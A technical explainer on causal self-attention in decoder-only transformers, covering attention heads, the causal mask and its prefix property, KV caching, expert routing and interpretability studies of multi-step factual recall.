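# Causal self-attention: how one-way information flow shapes what transformers compute and how far it can be traced

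## How a decoder-only transformer processes text

Most large language models use causal self-attention to carry information from one part of a text to another. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Nearly all the well-known ones are transformers, a kind of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). "Self-attention" means that, at each place in the text, the network computes a weighted average of information from places in that same text. "Causal" means that the average covers only the current place and the ones before it.

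The 2017 transformer had an encoder, which processed the source sentence with information flowing in both directions, and a decoder, which produced the translation from left to right. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 kept only the decoder, and most language models now follow this design. It fits the rule that the probability of a text equals the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each given the pieces before it. A model that can predict the next piece from the preceding ones can therefore compute the probability of a whole text, or write a new text piece by piece.

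Researchers who want to know how these models arrive at their outputs have claimed that the one-way order of causal self-attention makes a model's computation easier to trace, and that the averaging weights show what the model computes. Vaswani and colleagues expressed a hope like the second claim when they introduced the transformer, listing more interpretable models as a possible "side benefit". Both claims depend on how the parts of the network connect, which a five-word fragment can illustrate.

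### From text to a grid of vectors

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the fragment "So long and thanks for", which a good model should continue with "all". Before the network runs, a tokeniser cuts the text into units called tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Using single letters would make the sequence very long, while using whole words would require an enormous vocabulary and leave the model unable to handle new words, so practical systems use a mix of words and smaller pieces. Common words usually get their own token, and rarer ones are split into pieces such as "pre" or "ing". The English–German model of 2017 had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. In this example, we assume that each of the five words is one token, so the fragment has positions 1 to 5.

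The model then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. It learned these vectors, called embeddings, during training, and "thanks" starts with the same one wherever it occurs. Many models add a second vector that depends only on the token's position. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) explains that without position information, unmasked attention would treat the text as an unordered bag of words. Other models add this information inside the attention layers instead.

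From here on each position has its own running vector, and every layer changes that vector only by adding something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. It held 512 numbers in the 2017 model and can hold tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part, which most of the literature calls an MLP (multilayer perceptron). If x(l, i) stands for the state at position i after layer l, and x(0, i) for the embedding, then

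x(l, i) = x(l − 1, i) + attention output + MLP output.

Because the state is a running sum, what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it (Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this). A late attention layer can therefore read what a much earlier layer wrote at some position. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) bases its account of how models track characters' beliefs on this property.

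These states form a grid, with one column per token from left to right and one row per layer from bottom to top, starting above a row of embeddings. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a five-token fragment has 5 × 97 = 485 states. The text runs rightward and the computation runs upward, so a state can be computed later than another even if its token comes earlier in the text. In a forward pass, which is one run of the network from input tokens to output probabilities, the hardware can compute a whole row at once. When it does, the state above "So" at layer 40 is computed after the state above "for" at layer 3, though "So" is the first word of the text.

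### How an attention head combines positions

Another of Jurafsky and Martin's examples is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Predicting "are" rather than "is" after "cabinet" requires the information that the subject is plural. That information entered the grid in the column of "keys", three words back, and the attention layer moves it to the column of "cabinet".

The layer has several attention heads, eight in the 2017 model, which run in parallel. Each head multiplies the state at every position by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value, each 64 numbers long in that model. The query represents what would be relevant to this position. The key represents what this position contains, in a form that queries can match. The value is the content that passes to another position if that position's query matches the key well. In the example,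 a useful head might produce a query at "cabinet" that matches the key of a plural subject, and a value at "keys" that encodes the plural.

The head computes an attention score for how well position i matches position j by taking the dot product of i's query and j's key (multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results) and dividing it by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. If the entries of the query and key behave like independent random draws with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so for d = 64 a typical score before division is around 8 in size. Vaswani and colleagues divided by √d because they suspected that scores this large push the next step, the softmax, into a region where its gradients almost vanish and the network can hardly learn.

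The softmax turns scores into shares. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose that a position has scores of 1, 2 and 3 for three tokens. The exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09, which add up to 30.19, and the shares are

2.72 / 30.19 ≈ 0.09, 7.39 / 30.19 ≈ 0.24, 20.09 / 30.19 ≈ 0.67.

These shares are the attention weights. The head multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds the results. If the three values were the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output would be (0.09 + 0.67, 0.24 + 0.67) = (0.76, 0.91).

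The softmax weights always sum to 1, so raising one token's score lowers the weights of the others. If the first token's score rises from 1 to 3 and the other scores stay the same, the weights become roughly 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The third token's weight drops from 0.67 to 0.42 even though its own match with the query has not changed. Adding 10 to all three scores changes no weight, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores. A head must also distribute the full weight of 1 even when no token is relevant. How much a token affects the result depends on its value as well as its weight.

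For a whole text at once, one stacks the queries, keys and values of all positions as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V:

weights = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = weights × V.

The weights form a square table called the attention pattern, which has 25 entries per head for five tokens. The softmax is applied to each row separately. The formula makes all 25 entries positive, so "So" and "for" can each draw on the other. A decoder-only transformer adds a causal mask, which sets the weight to zero wherever a position would attend to a later one.

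### Why attention is the only route between positions

After attention comes the MLP. In the 2017 version it multiplies the state by a matrix that widens it from 512 numbers to 2,048, replaces every negative number with zero, and multiplies by another matrix that brings it back to 512:

MLP(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂.

The feed-forward network processes each position's state without using the states at other positions. Vaswani and colleagues describe it as applied to "each position separately and identically". Every position within a layer uses the same weights, but the weights differ between layers.

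Normalisation also acts on each token separately. Before each attention and MLP step, current models rescale each token's vector to keep its numbers in a manageable range. Jurafsky and Martin warn that the usual name, layer normalisation, is misleading, because the mean and standard deviation are computed within a single token's vector, not across the whole layer. The simpler variant in models such as Llama 2 skips the mean and also uses only that token's vector.

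Readers can check that only attention moves information between positions by going through Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode, which gives the complete forward pass of a GPT-style model in eleven lines. The embedding step processes each token separately, and the normalisation steps process each position separately. The MLP multiplies each column by the same matrices, the additions to the residual stream put a column's update back into that same column, and the final step converts each column into probabilities on its own. The only remaining line calls the attention layer, so if "thanks" influences the state above "for", some attention head must carry that influence there. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) bases a formal proposition on the same observation, stating that the residual stream is the only channel between a transformer's components and that only attention heads read it across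 positions.

The argument applies only to the standard design. A network with an added recurrent or convolutional layer running along the text would have another route for information to move between positions. How the tokeniser splits text also depends on neighbouring characters, so a later letter can affect which token stands at an earlier position, but that happens before the forward pass begins.

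Without attention, a transformer could not use earlier tokens when predicting what follows the current one. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, which turns each token into its embedding and the embedding directly into a prediction. At best, such a model learns which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Adding MLPs without attention would not remove this limit, since each column would still contain information only about its own token and position. The model would predict the same continuation for "for" at position 5 whether it came after "So long and thanks" or any other four words.

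### From the top row to a prediction

At the top of each column, the model multiplies the final state by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax over the vocabulary, rather than over text positions as in attention, turns the logits into probabilities. The column of "So" gives probabilities for the token at position 2, the column of "long" for the token at position 3, and the column of "for" for the next token, which is not yet in the text. To generate text, a program picks a token from that last distribution, say "all", appends it to the input and repeats.

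Because the final state is a sum, the logits are nearly a sum too. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) expresses them as one term for the embedding, one for each MLP and one for each attention head, so a researcher can estimate how much a given head directly raised the logit of "all". The logits are not exactly a sum of separate terms because the model normalises the final state before unembedding it, rescaling it by a factor that depends on all the terms together. Researchers usually treat this factor as a constant for the input at hand. Even then, each term captures only a component's direct effect, and a head may matter mostly through what later layers do with its output.

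### Where a head attends and what it copies

Vaswani and colleagues describe an attention layer as joining the results of all heads end to end, then multiplying them by an output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this matrix can be split into blocks, one per head, without changing the result. Each head then has its own output matrix and adds to the residual stream independently of the other heads in its layer.

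Written this way, a single head comes apart into two pieces. Let x_i be the (normalised) state at position i, as a row of numbers, and let W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O be the head's query, key, value and output matrices. Then

score from i to j = x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ / √d,

contribution of j to i = (weight from i to j) × x_j W_V W_O.

The query and key matrices appear only in the score, and only as the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. This product is called the QK circuit, and it determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices appear only in the contribution, as the product W_V W_O. This is the OV circuit, which determines what information the head copies from the positions it attends to and how that information is represented in the output. Elhage and colleagues justify this separation by imagining a model that is run twice, with the attention patterns recorded on the first run and held fixed on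 the second. If the model has only attention layers and no normalisation, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so all of the model's nonlinearity comes from computing the attention patterns.

In a model with one such layer, both circuits can be written out as tables over the vocabulary. The QK table scores every pair of current token and source token, and the OV table lists how attending to each source token changes the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of around 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Among the large entries, Elhage and colleagues found patterns such as "keep … in mind", where the head attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the probability of "mind". They also found a characteristic error. If the same head supports "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".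 This happens because the OV circuit's output depends only on the source token, "keep", so it promotes both "mind" and "bay". The current token, "in" or "at", affects only how strongly the head attends to "keep".

These results come from toy models with one or two attention layers and no MLPs. The same researchers said they had had much less success understanding MLPs. The algebra for a single head carries over to large models, but the tables do not, because heads above the first layer read states that already include the output of earlier heads and MLPs, not just token embeddings. What one head copies into a column can therefore change where a head in the next layer attends.

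## What the causal mask does

A decoder-only transformer applies the causal mask inside every attention layer, between the scores and the softmax. It adds a fixed table M to the table of scores:

weights = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M), with M_ij = 0 if j ≤ i and M_ij = −∞ if j > i.

Here i is the position that attends and j is the position it would read from. Adding 0 leaves a score unchanged. Adding −∞ makes the score's exponential 0, so the softmax gives position j no weight. Of the 25 entries in the attention pattern for "So long and thanks for", the 15 on or below the diagonal stay open. The first row has only one open entry, so at "So" every head puts its full weight of 1 on "So" itself, whatever the scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the mask "a structural constraint, not a learned preference". Training can change the scores but not M.

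Each position may attend to itself because the model predicts "for" from the state above "thanks", so that state should contain "thanks". Vaswani and colleagues got the same result in their translation decoder by shifting its input one place, so that the prediction for position i used only the words before i.

### Why the mask comes before the softmax

In the earlier example, a position had scores of 1, 2 and 3 for three tokens, which gave weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Suppose that this is position 2, so the third token comes later in the text. The masked scores are 1, 2 and −∞, their exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 0, and the weights are

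2.72 / 10.11 ≈ 0.27, 7.39 / 10.11 ≈ 0.73, 0.

With the same values as before, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the head's output is now (0.27, 0.73) instead of (0.76, 0.91).

The mask has to be applied before the softmax. Setting the third weight to zero afterwards leaves weights of 0.09 and 0.24 and removes the third token's value from the sum, but that token's score is still in the denominator. If a different third token had a score of 0 instead of 3, the exponentials would add up to 11.11 and the first two weights would be 0.24 and 0.67. The output at position 2 would change from (0.09, 0.24) to (0.24, 0.67) although only a later token had changed, and the rest of the network could learn to use that difference as a clue to the next word. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) marks masking after the softmax as wrong for this reason.

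Dividing the remaining weights by their sum removes the leak because the original denominator cancels: 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.24) ≈ 0.27, as before. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) notes the same equivalence for masks in general. Replacing the third score with 0 would not work, since e⁰ = 1 and the later token would still get a weight of about 0.09. Programs often add a very large negative number, such as −10⁹, instead of −∞. Its exponential is too small for the computer's number format, so the weight is still exactly zero.

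### The prefix property and its proof

Because the mask restricts every attention layer, the state at position i in any layer depends only on tokens 1 to i. Adding, removing or changing text after position i therefore does not affect that state.

The proof goes up the grid one layer at a time.

1. At the bottom, x(0, i) depends only on token i and on the number i, so the claim holds for the embeddings.
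2. Suppose that it holds for layer l − 1. A head in layer l computes the query for position i from x(l − 1, i), and the keys and values from the states x(l − 1, j). The mask removes every position j > i from both the weighted sum and the softmax denominator, so only keys and values with j ≤ i matter. By assumption, each of these depends only on tokens 1 to j, all of which are among tokens 1 to i. The head's output at i is therefore a function of tokens 1 to i.
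3. The rest of the layer (normalisation, the MLP and the additions to the residual stream) uses only the vector at position i. So x(l, i) is also a function of tokens 1 to i, and the argument repeats for the next layer.

The unembedding also works on one column at a time, so the predictions have the same property. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) writes out this induction in matrix form for a GPT-2-style model and calls the result "causal prefix invariance".

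If two texts begin "The keys", one about a cabinet and one about a piano, the model's state at "keys" is identical in both at every layer, because the mask blocks information from the later words that settle the meaning. The model can work out which keys are meant only at later positions, which is one reason the order of material in a prompt can affect the answer.

Besides the mask, the proof assumes that everything outside attention works on one position at a time and that nothing in the computation depends on the total length of the text. *CuBridge* (2026), which covers the code that runs attention on graphics processors, lists variants that replace the softmax with a simpler function divided by the sequence length. If that length counts the whole text, adding a word rescales the attention output at every earlier position, even though no earlier position attends to the new word.

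### Training on every position at once

The text "So long and thanks for all" provides five next-token predictions to train on, from "long" given "So" to "all" given the first five words. Because of the prefix property, each column gives the same prediction as it would if the text ended there. One forward pass over five columns yields all five predictions, and training can use their errors together.

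Without the mask, the state above "So" could draw on "long", and the model could learn to copy the answer. Sebastian Raschka points out that the training loss would then be low for the wrong reason. During generation, the next token does not exist yet, so the model has nothing to copy.

Running the model on each prefix separately would also avoid this problem, without a mask. Five predictions would then take 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 columns instead of 5, and 2,000 predictions would take about two million instead of 2,000.

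Recurrent networks, which predate transformers, also read from left to right and needed no mask, but they computed each position's state from the finished state of the position before it. Vaswani and colleagues identified this dependence as the obstacle to processing the positions of one text in parallel. A masked attention layer avoids it by using only the outputs of the layer below.

### Reusing earlier keys and values

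The prefix property also saves work during generation. After the model generates "all" and appends it, columns 1 to 5 stay the same, so only column 6 needs to be computed. At each layer, this computation uses the keys and values of the earlier positions, so programs keep them in memory in a KV cache. Programs don't need to keep the earlier queries, because each query is used only at its own position.

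*DropKV* (2026) describes the usual two stages of generation. In the prefill stage, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and caches its keys and values. In the decoding stage, it processes one new token at a time and adds that token's keys and values to the cache. In a decoder with six layers and eight heads of 64 numbers each, as in the 2017 Transformer, self-attention adds 6 × 2 × 512 = 6,144 numbers to the cache for every token.

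Ewer, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *ENTP*, compare the computation needed by a causal model that caches earlier results with that needed by a model that has no mask and must recompute everything for each new token. After n tokens, the computation for the next token grows in proportion to n with the cache and n² without the mask. Generating a whole text of n tokens takes computation that grows as n² and n³, respectively.

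Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, tested whether cached states match recomputed ones using HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require combining facts from two passages. In one condition, the model received the passages and the question together as a prompt. In the other, Pustovit ran the model on the passages alone, saved the cache, and loaded it before the model processed the question. The outputs were byte-for-byte identical on all 500 questions for Qwen3-8B and all 200 for Llama-3.1-8B.

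In another test, which added passages over several searches, the two conditions differed once, with 59 of 100 questions correct in one and 58 in the other. Pustovit treats this as noise. In exact arithmetic the results would be identical, but computers round their results, and the rounding can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026), which proposes that publishers supply documents as ready-made caches, therefore requires the same model and number format, and assumes code that always gives the same result for the same input.

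The property holds only for text added after a passage. When Pustovit computed caches for two passages separately and joined them, accuracy on 200 questions fell from 84% to 78%. When the model instead processed the second passage with the first already in the cache, accuracy was 84.5%. Pustovit attributes the loss to position numbers, since both separate caches started at 0. But the second passage's states also lacked any information from the first, so we can't determine from this experiment how much each problem contributed.

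### Three meanings of "causal"

"Causal" in "causal mask" refers to the order of the text. *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024) explains it as the built-in assumption that "future" inputs should not affect "past" ones, where "future" means further to the right in the text. Text order need not match the order of events. In "The glass broke because she dropped it", the effect comes before the cause, so the model's hidden state at "broke" cannot contain information from "dropped".

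Researchers who study the inside of models also use "causal" in the ordinary sense of cause and effect. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, call the mechanisms they found causal, meaning that changing the relevant internal features changed the model's output. The mask alone can only rule out such effects. It guarantees that replacing "for" cannot alter the state above "thanks". Whether "So" noticeably affects that state has to be tested by experiment, because the heads may give "So" almost no weight or copy nothing useful from it.

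"Causal language modelling" is the training objective of predicting each token from the ones before it. The mask lets a transformer train on this objective with less compute, but neither requires the other. One can train a masked transformer to classify film reviews from the hidden state at the last word, and Ewer and colleagues trained an unmasked transformer to predict next tokens.

### Next-token prediction without a mask

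Ewer and colleagues call a model causal if its i-th output depends only on the first i inputs. A masked decoder meets this definition automatically. An encoder, a transformer without the causal mask, can meet it if the program running it supplies only the tokens so far. To predict the token after "and", the program gives the encoder only "So long and", lets all three positions attend to one another, and takes the prediction from the last position. For the next token, it repeats the whole computation on "So long and thanks".

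The predictions of such a model have the prefix property, but its internal states do not. Because each added token can change the state above "So", the program cannot reuse earlier keys and values.

This difference also affects what the model can compute. Ewer and colleagues show that the two designs are equivalent with a single layer, because in both the last position attends to the whole prefix and the keys and values come straight from the embeddings. They also prove that, with two or more layers, each design can compute some functions that the other cannot reproduce exactly. The proofs assume that any vector can be an input token and do not cover approximate matches, so we can conclude little from them about models with a fixed vocabulary.

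In an experimental task called Count3, the model sees n numbers and must count the pairs that, added to the last number, give a multiple of n. The answer is this count modulo n. A small encoder learned the task almost perfectly, while small decoders failed. Llama-3 and GPT-4o still struggled after fine-tuning, even with code for the task in the prompt. The divisor changes with every added number, so a decoder's counts for shorter prefixes help little with the next one. Ewer and colleagues also argue that a decoder would need more and more layers as the sequence grows, but that argument depends on an unproved conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve Count3.

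The gap was smaller on ordinary web text, where the encoder reached a validation perplexity of 104.6 and the decoder 110.5. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, so lower is better. Both models were small and both scores are poor by current standards, so the result does not show that large models would benefit from dropping the mask. Training a large encoder this way would also take an enormous amount of compute.

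### BERT, prefix models and image tokens

In BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018, every token attends to the tokens on both sides. One added word can change every state from the first layer on, so the prefix property fails. BERT learns by predicting hidden tokens from the text before and after them. Researchers call this "masked language modelling", but that mask hides tokens and is unrelated to the causal mask. Ewer and colleagues also trained BERT to predict next tokens by rerunning it on each prefix, and it learned Count3.

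A prefix language model combines the two patterns by letting the input tokens attend to one another in both directions and applying the causal mask to everything after the input. If the input has p tokens, the state at each position from 1 to p depends on all p tokens, so the property fails there. It still holds at any later position i, where the state depends only on tokens 1 to i. A program can cache the input's states once the input is complete, but if a user then inserts another sentence into the input, the program has to recompute all of them. On Count3, prefix models did slightly better than ordinary decoders but still failed.

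Google's Gemma 3 similarly lets the 256 tokens that represent an image attend to one another in both directions, as Yang and colleagues describe. The prefix property fails for the individual image tokens, because the state of the first can depend on the last. It still holds if we count the whole image as one position, because the states inside it depend on nothing after the image, and the state of each later text token depends only on that token and what comes before it. Two-way attention within the image doesn't reveal the training targets, because the model predicts text tokens, not image tokens.

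*InterCMDM* (Yu and Fujiwara, 2026) uses a block pattern of this kind to generate the movements of two people. It divides a sequence into blocks and lets each position attend to its own block and all earlier ones. Some text diffusion models, which refine many tokens at once, also use such blocks. The induction proof still holds with "everything up to the end of the block" in place of "tokens 1 to i".

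### Sliding windows and sparse attention

A sliding-window layer lets each position attend only to itself and a fixed number of positions just before it. The window only removes entries that the causal mask allows, so the prefix property still holds, though the state at position i may depend on only some of tokens 1 to i. *Shared Global KV with Layer-Specific Local History* (2026) uses the window's limited reach to save computation. Each layer with a window of W positions extends the reach back by at most W − 1 positions, so a program can calculate which recent positions it must process to rebuild the cache, provided that it already has any keys and values the layers share across the whole text.

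Other sparse patterns keep the property for the same reason. *CuBridge* describes one that places several candidate answers after a single prompt, with each answer attending to the prompt and to its own earlier tokens. The states in the second answer then do not depend on the first answer, even though the first comes earlier in the sequence. If a model computes the sparse pattern from the text, the property holds only if the pattern at each position does not depend on later tokens.

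### When tokens compete for experts

The least obvious failures of the prefix property happen outside attention. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP in a layer with a set of smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In token-choice routing, each token goes to the experts that score highest for its state. This decision depends only on the state at that position, so the prefix property holds.

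In expert-choice routing, each expert instead takes the tokens that score highest for it. Suppose an expert takes two tokens and its scores for "So", "long" and "and" are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2, so it processes "So" and "long". If the text continues with "thanks", which scores 0.9, the expert processes "long" and "thanks" instead, and the state above "So" changes. The causal mask is still in place, but the proof fails at its third step because the MLP stage no longer treats each position separately.

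*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much information about later tokens could leak this way. If each token uses K experts on average, a share R of all experts, the assignments in one layer can carry more than K log₂((1 − R)/R) bits per token. With 2 of 16 experts, that is 2 × log₂ 7 ≈ 5.6 bits per layer, or about 50 bits over nine layers, which is more than the 15 bits needed to identify one token in a vocabulary of 32,000.

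That figure is a capacity, and a model might never learn to use it. Wang and colleagues trained a model with two billion parameters and varied the size of the group of tokens from which each expert chose. With groups of 512 tokens, the training loss showed an abnormal drop of about 10%. The drop disappeared when they shuffled the tokens before grouping them, so that neighbours in the text no longer competed with each other. This is good evidence that the model had been using information from later tokens.

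Letting experts choose from a whole batch of texts makes the leak harder to exploit, but a token's route then depends on which other texts are in the batch, as Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling*. *Lory* (2024) avoids the leak during training by dividing the text into segments and choosing each segment's experts based on the average state of the segment before it.

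Sun and colleagues instead give each expert a threshold estimated from scores in earlier training batches. A token goes to every expert whose threshold its score exceeds, regardless of the other tokens' scores, so the prefix property holds again. Their largest model, with 2.4 billion parameters, reached a loss 0.067 lower than a comparable token-choice model. They also applied thresholds to smaller models trained with expert choice. Evaluation loss was 2.910 for a model whose experts had selected from groups of about 2,000 tokens, and 2.843 for one with groups of about 512,000.

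## Which earlier computations a position can use

The prefix property means that the state at position i depends only on tokens 1 to i. The model computes many intermediate results from those tokens, but the state can use only some of them, because each attention layer reads only the output of the layer below.

### The dependence set

The dependence set of a state contains every other state that can influence it. In a standard decoder-only transformer it forms a rectangle on the grid:

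D(l, i) = all x(m, j) with m < l and j ≤ i.

As in the proof of the prefix property, each state depends directly only on states in the layer below, at its own and earlier positions. Tracing back from a state in layer l therefore never leads to a higher layer or a later position, so no state outside the rectangle can affect it. Any state inside the rectangle can, because the residual stream can carry that state's content up to layer l − 1 at the same position, where a head in layer l can read it.

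The rectangle has l × i states, or 12 for the state above "thanks" (position 4) at layer 3. That state can't use the column above "for" because of the mask. It also can't use the state above "So" at layer 3 or any higher state in that column because of the order of the layers, although "So" comes first in the text.

In GPT-3, the five-token fragment has 485 states, and the final state above "for" depends on 96 × 5 = 480 of them. The remaining five are that state itself and the final states above the first four words. No other position uses those four, because the model needs them only for its predictions.

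### Finished results that a layer cannot read yet

During generation, the model finishes the columns of the four earlier words, up to layer 96, before it processes "for". The cache therefore already holds their keys and values for layers 41 to 96, but layer 40 cannot use any of them when it computes its output at "for".

The blog post *information flow in transformers*, by nostalgebraist, compares the model to a computer program that runs one function once for each token. All the runs share a memory made of ordered blocks, each with one cell per position. Each run visits every block once, in order. At each block, it writes to its own position's cell, then reads that cell and the cells of all earlier positions. The blocks correspond to the keys and values of successive layers.

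Suppose the text so far is "Fido is a" and the next word should be "dog". The function writes to the first block before it has read anything, so that block contains "Fido", "is" and "a", each processed separately. The data it writes to the second block can combine them. A block that the function visits 80% of the way through can hold results of four times as much computation as one it visits after 20%, but only a fifth of the function remains to process them, compared with four fifths for the earlier block. nostalgebraist calls the data in early blocks "weak" and the data in late blocks "strong".

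This restriction lets training process all positions at once. One copy of the function runs for every token, and all copies run each block at the same time, so the copies at earlier positions have just computed whatever a later copy reads. If the copy for "is" could read the output of the last block for "Fido" in its first step, it would have to wait for the copy for "Fido" to finish, the copy for "a" would have to wait for "is", and so on. A text of 2,000 tokens in a model with 96 layers would then take 2,000 × 96 = 192,000 sequential layer steps instead of 96.

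The restriction applies during generation as well as training, even though generation produces tokens one at a time, so early blocks could read the late-block outputs of previous positions without extra waiting. The model has to perform the same computation in generation as in training, or its training would not prepare it for the task.

### Counting the routes between two positions

Within the rectangle, information can take many routes from position j to position i. At each of the L attention layers it either stays in its column or moves some number of positions to the right, and the moves must add up to i − j. The number of ways to divide i − j steps among L layers is

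C(i − j + L − 1, L − 1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With two layers and a distance of 2, this gives C(3, 1) = 3 routes: both steps in the first layer, both in the second, or one in each. With 12 layers and a distance of 10, it gives C(21, 11) = 352,716. With 96 layers and the same distance, there are about 29 trillion.

Only 12 of the 352,716 routes go from j to i in a single jump, one for each layer. Another 594 stop at one position in between, and the rest stop at two or more. The formula counts all the heads in a layer as one. In a model with 12 heads per layer, such as the smallest GPT-2, each jump can go through any of 12 heads, so a route with three jumps has 12³ = 1,728 versions.

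The causal mask reduces the number of routes information can take. In a text of 11 tokens, an unmasked model with 12 layers could send information from the first position to the last through any of the 11 positions after each of the first 11 layers, which makes 11¹¹, or about 285 billion routes. The mask leaves about 350,000 of these, or roughly one in 800,000. This gives some support to the claim that one-way order makes a computation easier to trace, since a researcher can ignore every route that goes from a later position to an earlier one. But nobody could check hundreds of thousands of routes one by one, and the order of the text doesn't show which of them carry information.

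### Two-step recall in one forward pass

The order of the layers matters most when one result depends on another. To continue "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model must find the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. Lennon's name is not in the text, so unless the model has a shortcut, it must produce the first answer during the forward pass and use it for the second lookup.

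The column for "Imagine" is the first that can contain this answer, because no earlier column has access to the title. If the answer appears there after layer 10 of 32, the last position, "is", can read it from layer 11 on, which leaves 22 layers for the second lookup. If it appears only after layer 28, four layers remain. The weights of layer 12 may well encode Lennon's marriage to Ono, but layer 12 has already run by then. A model can therefore fail to combine two facts even when its weights encode both. The one-step prompt "The spouse of John Lennon is" avoids this problem because the name is available from the first layer.

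Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this sequence in six Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia models with 32 to 80 layers. They built 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata, an online database of facts. For each model, they removed questions it could answer by a shortcut, for example if it still produced "Yoko Ono" when the prompt was shortened to "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it could answer each step separately.

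To find out what a state contained, they inserted it into a second prompt that led the model to describe it in words. Descriptions of states from the "Imagine" column named the performer in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. When Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, answered correctly, the first answer appeared in that column at layer 7.7 on average, and the second appeared in the last column at layer 16.9.

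In a test called attention knockout, Biran and colleagues also blocked attention from the last position to "Imagine" in seven layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed. Using this test and two ways of decoding states, they detected information passing between the two columns in 71% to 97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers.

Back-patching, a further experiment, copies a state from a higher layer into a lower layer of the same column and reruns the rest of the forward pass. Layers that had already run can then use a result computed after them. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, at least one choice of layers produced the correct answer. This suggests that the models often had the required knowledge in layers that the computation had already passed. However, a 32-layer model has hundreds of pairs of layers to try, so some of the successes may be luck.

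The evidence on timing is also mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the first answer appeared at layer 8.9 on average in correct cases and at 11.9 in failed ones, as one would expect if late answers cause failures. In four of the six models, it appeared later in failed cases, sometimes by a fraction of a layer, and in the other two it appeared slightly earlier. All six models are old, so their failure rates are weak evidence of what current models can do in one pass, though current models still run their layers in the same order.

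Decoding a name from a state does not prove that the model uses that name. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, uses "Texas" as an intermediate step when it completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The researchers intervened on features, which are directions in the model's internal state that correspond to recognisable properties of the text. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is better evidence of an intermediate step than decoding alone, though they found that a shortcut also contributed to the answer.

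### How word order changes two-step recall

In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", both relations come before the title, so the column of "Imagine" can use "spouse" and "performer". In the possessive form, "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the relations come after the name, so the column of "Mozart" can use neither relation, and the column of "mother" can't use "spouse". Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) report in *Back Attention* that models are less accurate with the possessive form, and they attribute the difference to the mask.

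Because of the prefix property, the state at "Mozart" is the same whether the text continues with "mother" or "father". Yu and colleagues found that this state contains information about both parents, Maria and Leopold, but does not favour either. The model selects one parent in higher layers, in the columns of "mother" and the last word.

The state at "mother" is likewise the same in "Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The high layers there contain "Maria", which is the answer to the first prompt. In the second, the answer is "Leopold", but a head at the last position may still copy "Maria". To see how often the intermediate answer interferes, Yu and colleagues checked which of three names Llama 2 7B ranked highest on 568 questions of this kind about people. The correct name (here Leopold) came first in 52.3% of cases, the intermediate one (Maria) in 42.4%, and the answer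 to "Mozart's spouse" (Constanze) in 5.3%.

In this 32-layer model, information about a person is mainly in layers 7 to 20, while layers 20 to 31 combine that information with a relation to identify a second person. In the failed cases, the last position picked up "Maria" at around layer 28. The few remaining layers raised the probability of "Leopold", but the copied information raised the probability of "Maria" more. Yu and colleagues therefore only partly agree that the failures occur because the first answer comes too late. In their account, the late layers still have some of the knowledge needed for the second step, but its effect is too weak to outweigh that of the intermediate answer.

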